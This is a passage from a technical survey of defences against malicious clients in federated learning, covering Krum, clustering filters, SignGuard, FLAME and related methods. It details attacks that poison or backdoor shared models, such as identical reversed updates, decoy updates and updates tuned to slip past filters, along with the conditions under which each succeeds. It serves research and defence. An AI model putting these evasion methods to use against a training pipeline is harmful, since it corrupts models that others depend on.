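| Data and rule | No attack | Noise | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
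| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, averaging | 98.4 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 36.7 |
| MNIST, Krum | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 48.7 |
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 49.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, averaging | 89.2 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 38.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, averaging | 67.3 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 60.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
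| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.1 |

Noise and sign flipping reduced the accuracy of Krum and Multi-Krum by at most 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Krum lost more accuracy from using a single client's update than from these attacks, since it was seven points behind averaging even without an attack. Multi-Krum, which averaged five updates, closed most of that gap.

The distance calculation explains the noise result, even though this noise isn't centred on zero. With 10,000 parameters, the shared mean of 0.25 moves all the attackers 25 units in the same direction, which adds 625 to their squared distance from the honest clients. But the random part adds 10,000 to that squared distance and 20,000 to the squared distance between two attackers, so they are too scattered to form a group despite their shared offset.

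Sign flipping is harder to explain. If attackers exactly reverse updates that have the same amount of noise as honest ones, the reversed updates are as close to each other as the honest updates are. With five attackers and five honest clients, Krum should then choose a reversed update about half the time. Kritharakis and colleagues do not say why this didn't happen.

Under averaging, accuracy on MNIST fell to 9.8%, about the level of random guessing, so the malicious updates were probably longer than the honest ones. Five mirror images of the same length would have nearly canceled the five honest updates, leaving the model about where it was when the attack began. Longer updates would also be more scattered. If they were twice as long, the squared distances between them would be four times as large, and Krum would reject them. The attackers could have produced longer updates by reversing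 every gradient during local training, since that would increase the model's error and usually its gradients as well.

### Where the same study found failures

Label flipping roughly halved the accuracy of Krum and Multi-Krum on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but hardly affected it on CIFAR-10, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The attackers' updates shared a common direction because they all trained on the same wrong task, without coordinating or using any knowledge of the filter.

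The study's own defence avoided this failure by measuring each client's loss on clean data held by the server and averaging only the clients in the low-loss group. Under label flipping, it reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST and 88.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Under noise and sign flipping, it was within half a percentage point of Multi-Krum, so the clean data made little difference against those attacks.

Kritharakis and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to malicious updates that were more similar to each other than the honest ones were. If that had been true in every round, Krum would have kept choosing malicious updates, and accuracy would have fallen close to zero, because the flipped labels are wrong for every class. But Krum's accuracy on MNIST was 48.7%, almost exactly half its normal level, and the study reports sharp fluctuations from round to round. This suggests that Krum chose malicious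 updates in about half the rounds and honest ones in the rest.

Krum's choices don't look random either. With random choices over about 35 rounds, the average accuracy of a run would typically vary by around eight points, but the reported variation for Krum on MNIST was only 0.07. Krum may have alternated between the two groups. After it selects an honest update, the label-flippers all have the same large correction to make, while the honest clients have little left to learn and their gradients are mostly noise. The clients trained with Adam, an optimiser that takes fairly large steps even when gradients are small, so noisy gradients could scatter the honest updates more widely than the malicious ones. Krum would then select a label-flipper's update, and in the next round the honest clients would share a common correction.

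## Grouping clients by direction and keeping the largest group

Krum scores each update separately. Some filters instead use a clustering algorithm to sort the updates into groups, then average all the updates in one group. Most of these filters compare the updates' directions rather than the distances between them, and keep the largest group on the assumption that most clients are honest.

### Two groups by cosine distance

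The simplest version uses agglomerative clustering, which builds groups by merging. The cosine distance between two updates is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The server

1. puts each of the n updates in a group of its own;
2. merges the two groups whose members have the smallest average cosine distance from each other, a criterion called average linkage;
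3. repeats step 2 until two groups remain;
4. averages the updates in the larger group.

Suppose the gradient in the running example has length 3 and the three attackers reverse their updates. The cosine distance is about 0.1 between two honest updates, 0.1 between two reversed ones, and 1.9 between an honest update and a reversed one. The algorithm therefore puts the seven honest updates in one group and the three reversed ones in the other. Unlike Krum, it doesn't need an estimate of f.

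The rule always splits the clients into two groups, even when their updates don't form two distinct clusters. If every client is honest, the server still discards the smaller group.

Independent random updates are harder for this rule to filter out than for Krum, which easily rejects them when they are large. Each one has a cosine distance of about 1 from every other update. The seven honest updates merge first, which leaves the honest group and three single attackers. The algorithm still has to merge twice, and the remaining distances are nearly equal, so it chooses what to merge almost at random. In roughly five rounds out of six, at least one attacker joins the honest group.

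Attackers can also exploit the forced split. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models as decoys. In the running example, suppose two attackers send backdoored updates at a cosine distance of 0.3 from the honest ones, and the third sends a reversed update as a decoy. The decoy is so far from the other updates that it ends up in a group by itself, and the server averages the backdoored updates with the honest ones.

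### The 2023 comparison

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested this clustering rule against Krum, the coordinate-wise median and several others. Five of their 20 clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and strongly non-IID data. In the non-IID data, some clients had no examples of some classes. Training lasted 6,000 rounds with FedSGD and 600 with FedAvg.

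The table shows percentage accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. In the "reversed mean" attacks, every attacker sends the honest mean multiplied by −0.5 or −100. In the "small shift" attack, the attackers move each coordinate of the honest mean by a fraction of that coordinate's standard deviation.

| Attack | Averaging | Krum | Median | Clustering | Clustering with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
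| None | 82.4 | 67.5 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Reversed mean, × 0.5 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 44.4 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Reversed mean, × 100 | 10.0 | 50.6 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 81.3 |
| Sign flipping | 57.6 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 61.9 | 77.9 |
| Label flipping | 75.9 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Small shift | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 77.5 | 10.0 |
| Noise | 10.0 | 60.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |

Plain clustering was more accurate than both Krum and the median when there was no attack, and also under the small reversed mean, label flipping and small shift attacks. It was less accurate than both under the large reversed mean and sign flipping. Under noise, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, while Krum's was 60.3%. With FedAvg, clustering fell to 10% under the large reversed mean, sign flipping and noise, while Krum stayed above 70% and the median at 65% or more.

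Clustering had its biggest advantage on non-IID data. With FedSGD on non-IID CIFAR-10, Krum and the median scored 10% even without attackers, while clustering scored 79.4%.

However, plain averaging did about as well as clustering in most of these cases. The two methods' accuracies were within five percentage points of each other in 53 of the 56 combinations of data, training method and attack. The only large difference was for the small shift in the table. This suggests that the rule usually left most of the attackers in the group it kept.

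The directions of honest updates may partly explain this. Li and colleagues found that with FedSGD, cosine similarities between honest updates varied widely and many were negative. A forced split can then set aside one unusual client and keep the other 19. But clustering still failed with FedAvg on IID data, where honest updates pointed in almost the same direction and reversed updates should have been easy to separate.

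### Why the server also has to check length

Li and colleagues attribute the failures under noise and the large reversed mean to the length of the malicious updates. Cosine distance ignores length, so the filter keeps an honest update that an attacker has multiplied by 1,000, and the model jumps far past the point where the error is lowest.

This doesn't explain how reversed updates got through, since their direction was also wrong. But long updates make any mistake by the filter far more damaging. If all five attackers send the honest mean multiplied by −100 and the server averages all 20 updates, the model moves about 24 times the honest mean in the wrong direction. One such round among hundreds could ruin the model.

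Li and colleagues therefore proposed ClippedClustering, which shortens any update longer than a threshold before grouping. The threshold is the median length of all updates the server has received so far, which a malicious minority can't push beyond the range of honest lengths. Clipping doesn't change the angles between updates, so a given set of updates still falls into the same two groups. It helps by limiting the damage when attackers are in the larger group.

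Clipping raised accuracy from 10.0% to 81.3% under the large reversed mean but reduced it from 77.5% to 10.0% under the small shift. The study doesn't explain the drop. Nguyen and colleagues also found that honest updates became shorter in later rounds, so a threshold set at the median length over the whole history can let late attackers send updates longer than the current honest ones.

An attacker who knows the rule can keep its update within the length limit and choose a direction that the clustering will accept. In an attack designed by Li and colleagues, the attackers first cluster the honest updates alone and measure the average similarity between the two resulting groups. They then all send the same vector, which points as far as possible from the honest mean while staying slightly more similar to the larger group than that average. With FedSGD on IID data, ClippedClustering lost little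 accuracy when up to 15% of clients were such attackers, but on non-IID data training diverged at 15%.

### SignGuard

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, built a filter called SignGuard that checks length and then groups clients by the signs of their coordinates. In each round, the server

1. computes the median length M of the updates and accepts those between 0.1M and 3M;
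2. picks 10% of the coordinates at random and computes the shares of positive, negative and zero values in each update;
3. groups the clients by these three shares, using an algorithm called mean-shift that chooses the number of groups itself, and accepts the largest group;
4. averages the updates that passed both tests, after shortening any that are longer than M.

The filter uses signs because a small shift can reverse many of them. If honest clients' values for a coordinate have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, subtracting 0.3 standard deviations from the mean gives −0.002. Such a shift moves the update only slightly, but repeating it across thousands of coordinates noticeably increases the share of negative values.

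Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, on IID data. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.9% accuracy under the small-shift attack, compared with 42.6% for Multi-Krum and 93.2% for averaging without attackers.

SignGuard was weaker against sign flipping, reaching 88.6% accuracy compared with Multi-Krum's 92.4%. Reversing an update only swaps its shares of positive and negative values, which were nearly equal in this network. If 50.5% of the values in an honest update are positive, 49.5% are positive after the reversal. In the running example, a 10% sample contains 1,000 coordinates, and chance alone moves the measured share by about 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1-point change from the reversal. Under this attack, SignGuard admitted 39% of the malicious updates and rejected 31% of the honest ones.

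A variant that also uses cosine similarity admitted only 10% of the reversed updates and raised accuracy to 92.5%. The basic version has another weakness, because the share of each sign doesn't show which coordinates are positive. An attacker could shuffle the coordinates of an honest update. This would scramble its direction without changing its length or its share of each sign.

### FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME against backdoors, including attacks that use decoys or plant several backdoors at once. It doesn't try to remove every malicious update. The server

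1. computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients;
2. runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that gathers densely packed points into groups and labels the rest as outliers, with a minimum group size of n/2 + 1;
3. shortens each accepted update to at most the median length of all updates in that round;
4. averages the accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median length.

The minimum group size addresses both problems with the forced split. With ten clients, a group needs at least six members, so three attackers cannot form one on their own, however similar their updates are. The server can treat both decoys and backdoored updates as outliers without putting them in the same group. It can also accept every client when all of them are honest.

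The paper explains that enlarging an update doesn't change its cosine distances. But the published algorithm computes cosine distances between the clients' whole models, each of which is the previous global model plus that client's update. If the global model has length L, much longer than the updates, the cosine distance between two clients' models is roughly the squared Euclidean distance between their updates, ignoring any difference along the global model's direction, divided by 2L². The filter is then close to one that uses Euclidean distance, so enlarging an update increases its distance from the others.

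The noise is meant to remove backdoors that pass the filter, but it also harms the model. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much noise this took in a test on network traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

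Clipping was also important. Without it, clustering and the same small amount of noise removed the backdoor, but accuracy was only 80.5%.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 81.9% to zero while keeping 91.9% accuracy on ordinary images. Krum raised the attack's success rate to 100%. FLAME also withstood the informed attackers tested in the paper, but its filter alone did not. FLAME failed when more than half the clients were malicious.

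### Which group to trust

A clustering filter splits the updates into groups and then chooses which group to keep. FLAME's density clustering improves the split, but even a perfect split doesn't show which group came from honest clients.

Suppose that in the running example the gradient has length 1 and the three attackers send identical updates and form a separate group. The average cosine distance is about 0.5 within the honest group and 0 within the malicious one. A server that keeps the largest group keeps the seven honest clients, while one that keeps the densest group keeps the attackers. Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold instead treats close similarity between clients as a sign of an attack and gives those clients less weight.

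Even the largest-group rule can fail if the algorithm leaves outliers ungrouped. Late in training, honest updates are nearly at right angles to one another, so a density algorithm may label them all as outliers. The three identical updates then form the largest group because they form the only one. FLAME's minimum group size prevents this, but may leave the server with no group to accept.

Other defences use evidence from several rounds. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021) combines clustering in each round with patterns over time. *FedCut* (2022) uses a graph to link the similarities between clients across rounds, and cites evidence that defences without this history can do worse against colluding clients.

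However, a server that uses updates from past rounds to find and trust the most stable group can end up choosing the attackers. Attackers can send the same vector every round, which gives their consecutive updates a cosine similarity of 1. An honest client draws new examples each round, so in this example the similarity between its consecutive updates is only about 0.5.

Honest clients with different data cause another problem, because they may form several groups. If n − f honest clients split into k equal groups and the attackers form one group, the attackers have the largest group when

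f > (n − f)/k, or f/n > 1/(k + 1).

If the honest clients form one group, attackers need more than half of all clients to form the largest group. If the honest clients split evenly into two groups, attackers need more than a third, and with ten groups, such as one for each digit in MNIST, they need about 9%. Attackers can also make a smaller honest group the largest by imitating it. If seven honest clients split into groups of four and three, three attackers who imitate the smaller group bring it to six members, enough to meet FLAME's minimum.

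Splits among honest clients are common enough that other researchers use clustering to find them. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) divides clients into two groups by cosine similarity so that clients with the same data distribution end up together. It does this once the shared model has stopped improving, when the average gradient is zero. If the two groups are equal in size, their mean gradients must cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. A filter that classifies updates pointing the wrong way as malicious would treat one of these honest groups as sign-flippers.

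Keeping several groups avoids having to choose one. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) averages each group separately and returns the result only to that group's members, so attackers in their own group harm only themselves. Its reported attack success rates are 0% to 5%, even with a malicious majority. However, each model learns from fewer clients, and the split has to be more accurate. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) counts both Byzantine clients and honest clients in the wrong group as "bad machines". Splitting can also raise the attackers' share, since three attackers among ten clients are 30% of the total but 43% of a group they share with four honest clients.

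### GShield and EnCAgg

Two recent designs use additional information to decide which group to trust. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no attackers are present in the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In these rounds, the server computes cosine similarities between gradients of the network's last layer and divides the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. It keeps the larger, denser group and records the mean and standard deviation of that group's similarity scores. In later rounds, it accepts any client whose score is within a set number of standard deviations of that mean.

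Sameera and colleagues tested GShield only against targeted label flipping. Between 5% and 25% of the 50 clients were malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round. The table shows the percentage of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly, after five safe rounds. The other methods were FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each coordinate before averaging.

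| Data | GShield, 5% malicious | Best other method | GShield, 25% malicious | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 79.5 | 36.2 | 76.8 | 0.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 91.1 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.9 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| EMNIST digits | 99.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 87.3 |

The gain of 43% to 65% in the paper's abstract matches a single setting, CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% malicious clients. GShield's advantage at 5% was much smaller on the other data, but it grew with the number of attackers.

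GShield depends on attacker-free early rounds and keeps the profile from those rounds for the rest of training. Honest updates become less similar in direction as the gradient shrinks, so GShield could later reject honest clients. Sameera and colleagues list updating the profile as future work, along with tests against backdoors and colluding attackers.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume instead that the server knows at least two honest clients. EnCAgg doesn't need an honest majority, because these clients identify the trusted group. In each round, the server

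1. finds the two directions in which the updates vary most, and represents each update by its position along them;
2. sets a clustering radius from the distance between two of the known honest clients;
3. groups the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points lying within that radius of each other;
4. trusts the group that contains those two clients or, if they are outliers, the group nearest to them;
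5. drops members of that group that are more than three radii from every known honest client.

A second round of clustering is meant to recover honest outliers. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted group, and these points can connect scattered honest updates to it. The server discards the artificial points before averaging.

Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation against three attacks: the small-shift attack; Min-Max, which keeps malicious updates within the largest distance between honest ones; and UA-FedRec, which targets recommendation systems. With 60% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, EnCAgg kept between 80.4% and 81.5% accuracy, close to its 81.6% without attackers. Under the small shift and Min-Max, the accuracy of every other method fell to about 20% or less. Malicious clients could behave honestly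 in any round, so at most 60% of the updates in a round were malicious.

An attacker could also hide changes outside the two directions the filter uses. In the running example, it could match the honest updates along those two and alter the other 9,998. The server doesn't clip the updates it averages, so these changes could be large. But a large change shared by several attackers would increase the variation in that direction, so the server would probably choose it as one of the two. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind in which the attacker had full knowledge of the filter and the honest updates. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy, while the next best method kept 76.1%.

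Neither of EnCAgg's main comparisons includes the simple baseline of training only on the clients the server already knows to be honest. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of EnCAgg's accuracy when most clients are malicious comes from the clustering.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a simpler rule, a threshold on each client's cosine similarity to the sum of all clients' weights. Proving a threshold comparison correct takes less computation than proving a clustering decision, so outsiders can check that the server applied the rule honestly. The reported average accuracy loss is below 4%. Attackers also contribute to the sum, and the method still assumes that no more than half of the clients are malicious.

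## Identical reversed updates: a malicious cluster that Krum selects

Attackers who all send the same vector form the tightest group possible, because the distance between any two of their updates is zero. FLAME ignores such a group unless it contains more than half the clients, but Krum has no minimum group size. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) showed that identical updates can make Krum move the model in the wrong direction, even when f attackers among n clients satisfy Krum's requirement that 2f + 2 < n.

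Each attacker sends −ε·ḡ, where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates in that round and ε is a positive number the attackers choose. At ε = 1 they send the honest mean reversed, and at ε = 0.1 the reversed mean is a tenth as long. The attack is crafted and untargeted, and it assumes the attackers can see the honest updates.

### Inner-product manipulation

As in the first condition of Byzantine resilience, the important quantity is the inner product ⟨g, F⟩ of the true gradient g and the server's output F. If it is negative, a small step raises the model's error. Xie and colleagues call an attack that makes it negative "inner-product manipulation". They call a rule tolerant if ⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0. This condition is weaker than (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, so a rule that fails it is not (α, f)-Byzantine resilient either.

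Near-zero random updates only stall training, because on average they have no component along g. Giving them a shared, reversed direction makes the model worse.

The paper's example has one parameter, six honest clients and three attackers. The honest mean is about 0.217 and each attacker sends −0.1, so ε is about 0.46. Krum scores each update by its distance to its 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours.

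| Update | Sender | Krum score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | malicious (all three) | 0.0244 |
| 0 | honest | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | honest | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | honest | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | honest | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | honest | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | honest | 0.4320 |

Two of each attacker's four neighbours are the other attackers, whose identical updates add nothing to its score. The other two are the honest updates at 0 and 0.02, which add 0.01 and 0.0144. Krum therefore selects −0.1, although no honest client sent a negative number. The attackers could send values as low as −0.22, slightly more than a full reversal, before Krum would select the honest update at 0.14 instead.

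### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of the paper gives conditions under which the attack must succeed, whatever the number of parameters. It assumes that

- n − 2f = 3, which is the largest number of attackers that Krum's requirement allows when n is odd;
- all honest updates have the same mean g;
- no honest update is further from ḡ than the length of ḡ itself, so ‖Vᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ ‖ḡ‖²;
- any two honest updates are at least some distance β > 0 apart, so ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² ≥ β²;
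- all f attackers send −ε·ḡ, with ε > 0 small enough that ε²‖ḡ‖² ≤ β²;
- the number of honest clients satisfies n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Under these assumptions, Krum's output F satisfies ⟨g, E[F]⟩ < 0. The proof compares an attacker's highest possible score with an honest client's lowest possible score.

An attacker has n − f − 2 neighbours. Its f − 1 accomplices are at distance zero and, because n − 2f = 3, they fill all but two of these places. The last two neighbours are honest. Each is at most ‖ḡ‖ from ḡ, and ḡ is (1 + ε)‖ḡ‖ from the attacker's update, so the triangle inequality puts each within (2 + ε)‖ḡ‖ of the attacker. The attacker's score is therefore at most

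2(2 + ε)²‖ḡ‖².

An honest client also has n − f − 2 neighbours. Its squared distance to an honest neighbour is at least β², and so at least ε²‖ḡ‖². A malicious neighbour is at least (1 + ε)‖ḡ‖ − ‖ḡ‖ = ε‖ḡ‖ away. Whatever the mix of neighbours, the honest score is at least

(n − f − 2)·ε²‖ḡ‖².

If this lower bound exceeds the attackers' upper bound, Krum outputs −ε·ḡ, which has an expected value of −ε·g. This condition rearranges to the last assumption in the list.

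At ε = 1, the theorem requires more than 20 honest clients, so the smallest case is 21 honest clients and 18 attackers. At ε = 0.5 it requires more than 52 honest clients, and at ε = 0.1 more than 884.

Xie and colleagues advise attackers to choose a small ε, and their experiment supports this, although by these numbers a small ε would seem to make the attack harder. The contradiction arises because the proof uses ε‖ḡ‖, a bound that shrinks towards zero with ε, as the distance from an honest client to each of its neighbours. The real distances between honest updates do not depend on ε.

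The assumptions also set an upper limit on ε. If h honest updates all lie within ‖ḡ‖ of their mean, the average squared distance between two of them is at most 2h/(h − 1) times ‖ḡ‖². The smallest squared distance can't exceed this average, so ε can be at most √(2h/(h − 1)). With 13 honest clients, this limit is 1.47, but the theorem needs ε above 1.49. The theorem therefore covers no case with fewer than 14 honest clients.

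The nine-client example breaks several of these assumptions, and the attack still works. Xie and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### When identical updates win under the noise model

The noise model gives a sharper condition, calculated for this reference rather than taken from the 2019 paper. Suppose f attackers send the same fixed vector at an offset Δ from g, and the honest updates have independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

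An attacker's f − 1 accomplices add nothing to its score, which leaves (n − f − 2) − (f − 1) = n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours. The expected squared distance to each is Δ² + dσ². An honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers, more than enough to fill its n − f − 2 places, each at an expected squared distance of 2dσ². If the attackers are no closer to it than those peers are, the expected scores are

attacker: (n − 2f − 1)(Δ² + dσ²)

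honest client: 2(n − f − 2)·dσ².

The attacker scores lower when

Δ² < dσ²·(n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

This condition also holds when Δ² is below dσ², which puts the attackers closer to an honest client than its honest peers are. The attackers then appear among that client's neighbours and lower its score, but they lower their own scores at least as much, so Krum still selects one of them.

In the running example, Krum selects the reversed update when Δ² < 7/3, which means an offset below about 1.53. If the gradient g has length 1 and the three attackers send −0.5g, their offset is 1.5. Each attacker then scores 3 × (2.25 + 1) = 9.75, while an honest client scores 5 × 2 = 10. The margin is small, but with Gaussian noise in 10,000 coordinates each score has a standard deviation of less than 0.1, so Krum would select the reversed update in nearly every round.

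Attackers who don't know g have to use the honest mean ḡ, which contains some noise. With seven honest clients, this noise raises the score at ε = 0.5 to about 10.3, so the attack fails. Reducing ε to 0.46 makes it succeed again.

A reversed update −ε·g lies (1 + ε)‖g‖ from g, so the larger ε is, the shorter the gradient must be for Krum to select the update. The table shows the longest gradient at which Krum selects these updates, as a multiple of the spread of the honest updates.

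| ε | n = 10, f = 3 | n = 25, f = 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Attackers with a small ε can begin earlier in training, but each selected update does less damage. At ε = 0.1, each one moves the model backwards a tenth as far as the true gradient would move it forwards. If the gradient gets longer as the model gets worse, it eventually exceeds the limit in the table, and Krum selects honest updates again. The model could then hover around that point instead of getting steadily worse.

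### Why more colluders can move further away

Unlike attackers that send independent random updates, attackers that send identical updates help each other, because each is at distance zero from all the others. If the total number of clients is fixed, adding one attacker removes two honest neighbours from each attacker's score. The new attacker replaces one of them, and Krum drops the other because it counts fewer neighbours when f is larger. An honest client's score loses only one neighbour.

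With ten clients, Krum can select a single attacker's update only if its offset is less than the spread of the honest updates. The limit rises to 1.18 times that spread for two attackers and 1.53 times for three. With 25 clients, the limit is 1.25 times the spread for five attackers and 3.32 times for eleven.

In a large federation, the limit depends almost entirely on the malicious share p and approaches 1/√(1 − 2p) honest spreads. It is 1.12 when p is 10%, 1.58 at 30% and 3.16 at 45%, and it grows without bound as p approaches one half.

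El Mhamdi and colleagues compare statistical rules such as Krum to voting. If the honest majority's gradients look like random noise, the majority does not agree, and a Byzantine minority controls the result. In the running example, the seven honest clients form a majority, but any two of their updates are about 1.4 honest spreads apart, while the three attackers send identical updates.

Multi-Krum gives honest clients more influence than Krum does. If it averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores, and the malicious updates score lowest, the average contains all f malicious updates and n − 2f honest ones. The average points opposite to the gradient only if ε·f > n − 2f. With three attackers among ten clients, this requires an ε above 1.33, and at ε = 0.5 the average keeps 36% of the gradient. With eleven attackers among 25 clients, any ε above 0.27 reverses the average.

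### Why Krum's proof does not rule this out

In the running example, the update −0.5g is 1.5 honest spreads from g. Proposition 1, Krum's 2017 guarantee, allows up to 9.1, which is far too loose to exclude vectors that point backwards when the gradient has length 1.

Xie and colleagues accept the earlier theorems but argue that a bounded distance is not enough. This is a little unfair to Blanchard and colleagues, whose definition already requires a positive inner product. The introduction to *Fall of Empires* also states that the attacks work "even when the assumptions and theorems presented in these papers are valid". For Krum, this cannot include the noise assumption, because whenever that assumption holds, the expected output points within 90 degrees of g. The paper later acknowledges that the assumption becomes less likely to hold as training converges.

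Krum selects a reversed update when the spread of the honest updates is greater than (1 + ε)·√((n − 2f − 1)/(n − 3)) times the gradient's length.

| n | f | Krum's 2017 proof covers a spread below | Reversed updates win with a spread above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.21‖g‖ | 1.00(1 + ε)‖g‖ |
| 10 | 2 | 0.17‖g‖ | 0.85(1 + ε)‖g‖ |
| 10 | 3 | 0.11‖g‖ | 0.65(1 + ε)‖g‖ |
| 18 | 5 | 0.083‖g‖ | 0.68(1 + ε)‖g‖ |
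| 25 | 11 | 0.017‖g‖ | 0.30(1 + ε)‖g‖ |

With eleven attackers among 25 clients, neither condition applies when the spread is between 0.017 and 0.30(1 + ε) times the gradient's length. Krum can still select identical malicious updates in this range, but only if they are close to g. If the spread is 0.1‖g‖, they can be at most 0.33‖g‖ from g. The attackers could shorten the gradient by a third or turn it by about 19 degrees, so training would slow down but continue in roughly the right direction.

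Some of this gap arises because the proof allows a malicious winner to have f malicious neighbours. The winner is itself one of the f attackers, so it can have at most f − 1. With eleven attackers among 25 clients, it must therefore have at least two honest neighbours, not one. Bareilles and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which covers spreads up to 0.20‖g‖, for a version of Krum that uses one more neighbour. In that version, reversed updates need a spread above 0.36(1 + ε)‖g‖ to be selected, so the remaining gap is much smaller.

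Better attacks might also close part of the gap. Eleven attackers could centre their vector on two particular honest updates, shifted by −(1 + ε)g, instead of on g itself, but this would lower the required spread only from 0.302(1 + ε) to 0.295(1 + ε) times the gradient's length. Uneven noise could matter more, because Krum's proof has to hold for any noise with the given variance, while the calculation for reversed updates assumes that all honest pairs are about equally far apart.

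*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) reports that the literature offered only sufficient conditions for Byzantine resilience, such as this limit on the ratio of noise to gradient, and no necessary ones. Above the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, but an attack may still fail. In the case El Mhamdi and colleagues measured, with five attackers among 18 clients, the guarantee stops holding at a ratio of 0.08, but Krum would select reversed updates only above 0.68.

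The difference affects how much data a defence needs. Suppose the honest spread equals the gradient's length. With eleven attackers among 25 clients, batches eleven times larger would stop identical reversed updates for any ε, while the 2017 proof requires batches 3,438 times larger. In the running example, the corresponding factors are 2.3 and 83. The smaller increases in batch size protect only against this attack.

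### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each computing its gradient from 50 images. The model had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. In each round of the attack on Krum, eleven randomly chosen clients replaced their gradients with −ε times the mean of the other fourteen clients' gradients. The attacks began only after the model had made some progress, for example at epoch 100. Each result is an average over ten runs.

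They tried ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Krum failed when ε was small and at ε = 1, but it withstood the attack when ε was large. The paper plots accuracy and training loss as curves and does not state the accuracies.

Theorem 2 predicts none of these failures. With 14 honest clients, it requires ε to be above about 1.38, and its other assumptions limit ε to at most 1.47. All four tested values lie outside that range.

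The noise model fits the results better. When attackers use the mean of 14 honest updates, the model predicts that the attack succeeds at ε = 1 if the honest spread is more than 0.61 times the gradient's length, and at ε = 10 if the spread is more than about seven times that length. Any ratio between these two values would produce the observed pattern of success at ε = 1 and failure at ε = 10.

This also explains why an earlier test missed the problem. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an "omniscient" attacker who reversed the gradient and scaled it to a large length. Xie and colleagues point out that this is nearly their own attack with a large ε. Krum handles that case well because the large length makes the malicious updates easier to reject.

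The coordinate-wise median has the opposite weakness. Attackers can send very large reversed updates without losing influence, because the median ignores how far away extreme values are. In the paper's example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with twelve attackers among 25 clients, the median failed when ε was positive and stopped making progress at ε = 0. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can therefore keep the same direction and change only the length of the update.

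The "reversed mean" attacks in the 2023 comparison by Li and colleagues are the same attack with fewer attackers, five of 20 clients. Krum's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 is consistent with Krum selecting an attacker's update in some rounds late in training. Under the noise model, this can happen only when the gradient is shorter than about 0.9 honest spreads. But the noise model cannot explain why Krum lost even more accuracy at ε = 100, because updates this long should never have the lowest score.

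## Malicious updates placed inside the honest spread

Krum limits how far a malicious update can lie from the honest mean, but not in which direction. In the running example, three attackers who send identical updates can use an offset of up to about 1.53. They can put the whole offset into one parameter or spread it thinly over all parameters, instead of pointing it against the gradient. Researchers developed a filter called Bulyan in response to the first attack, but the second attack defeated it.

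### One large change in a single coordinate

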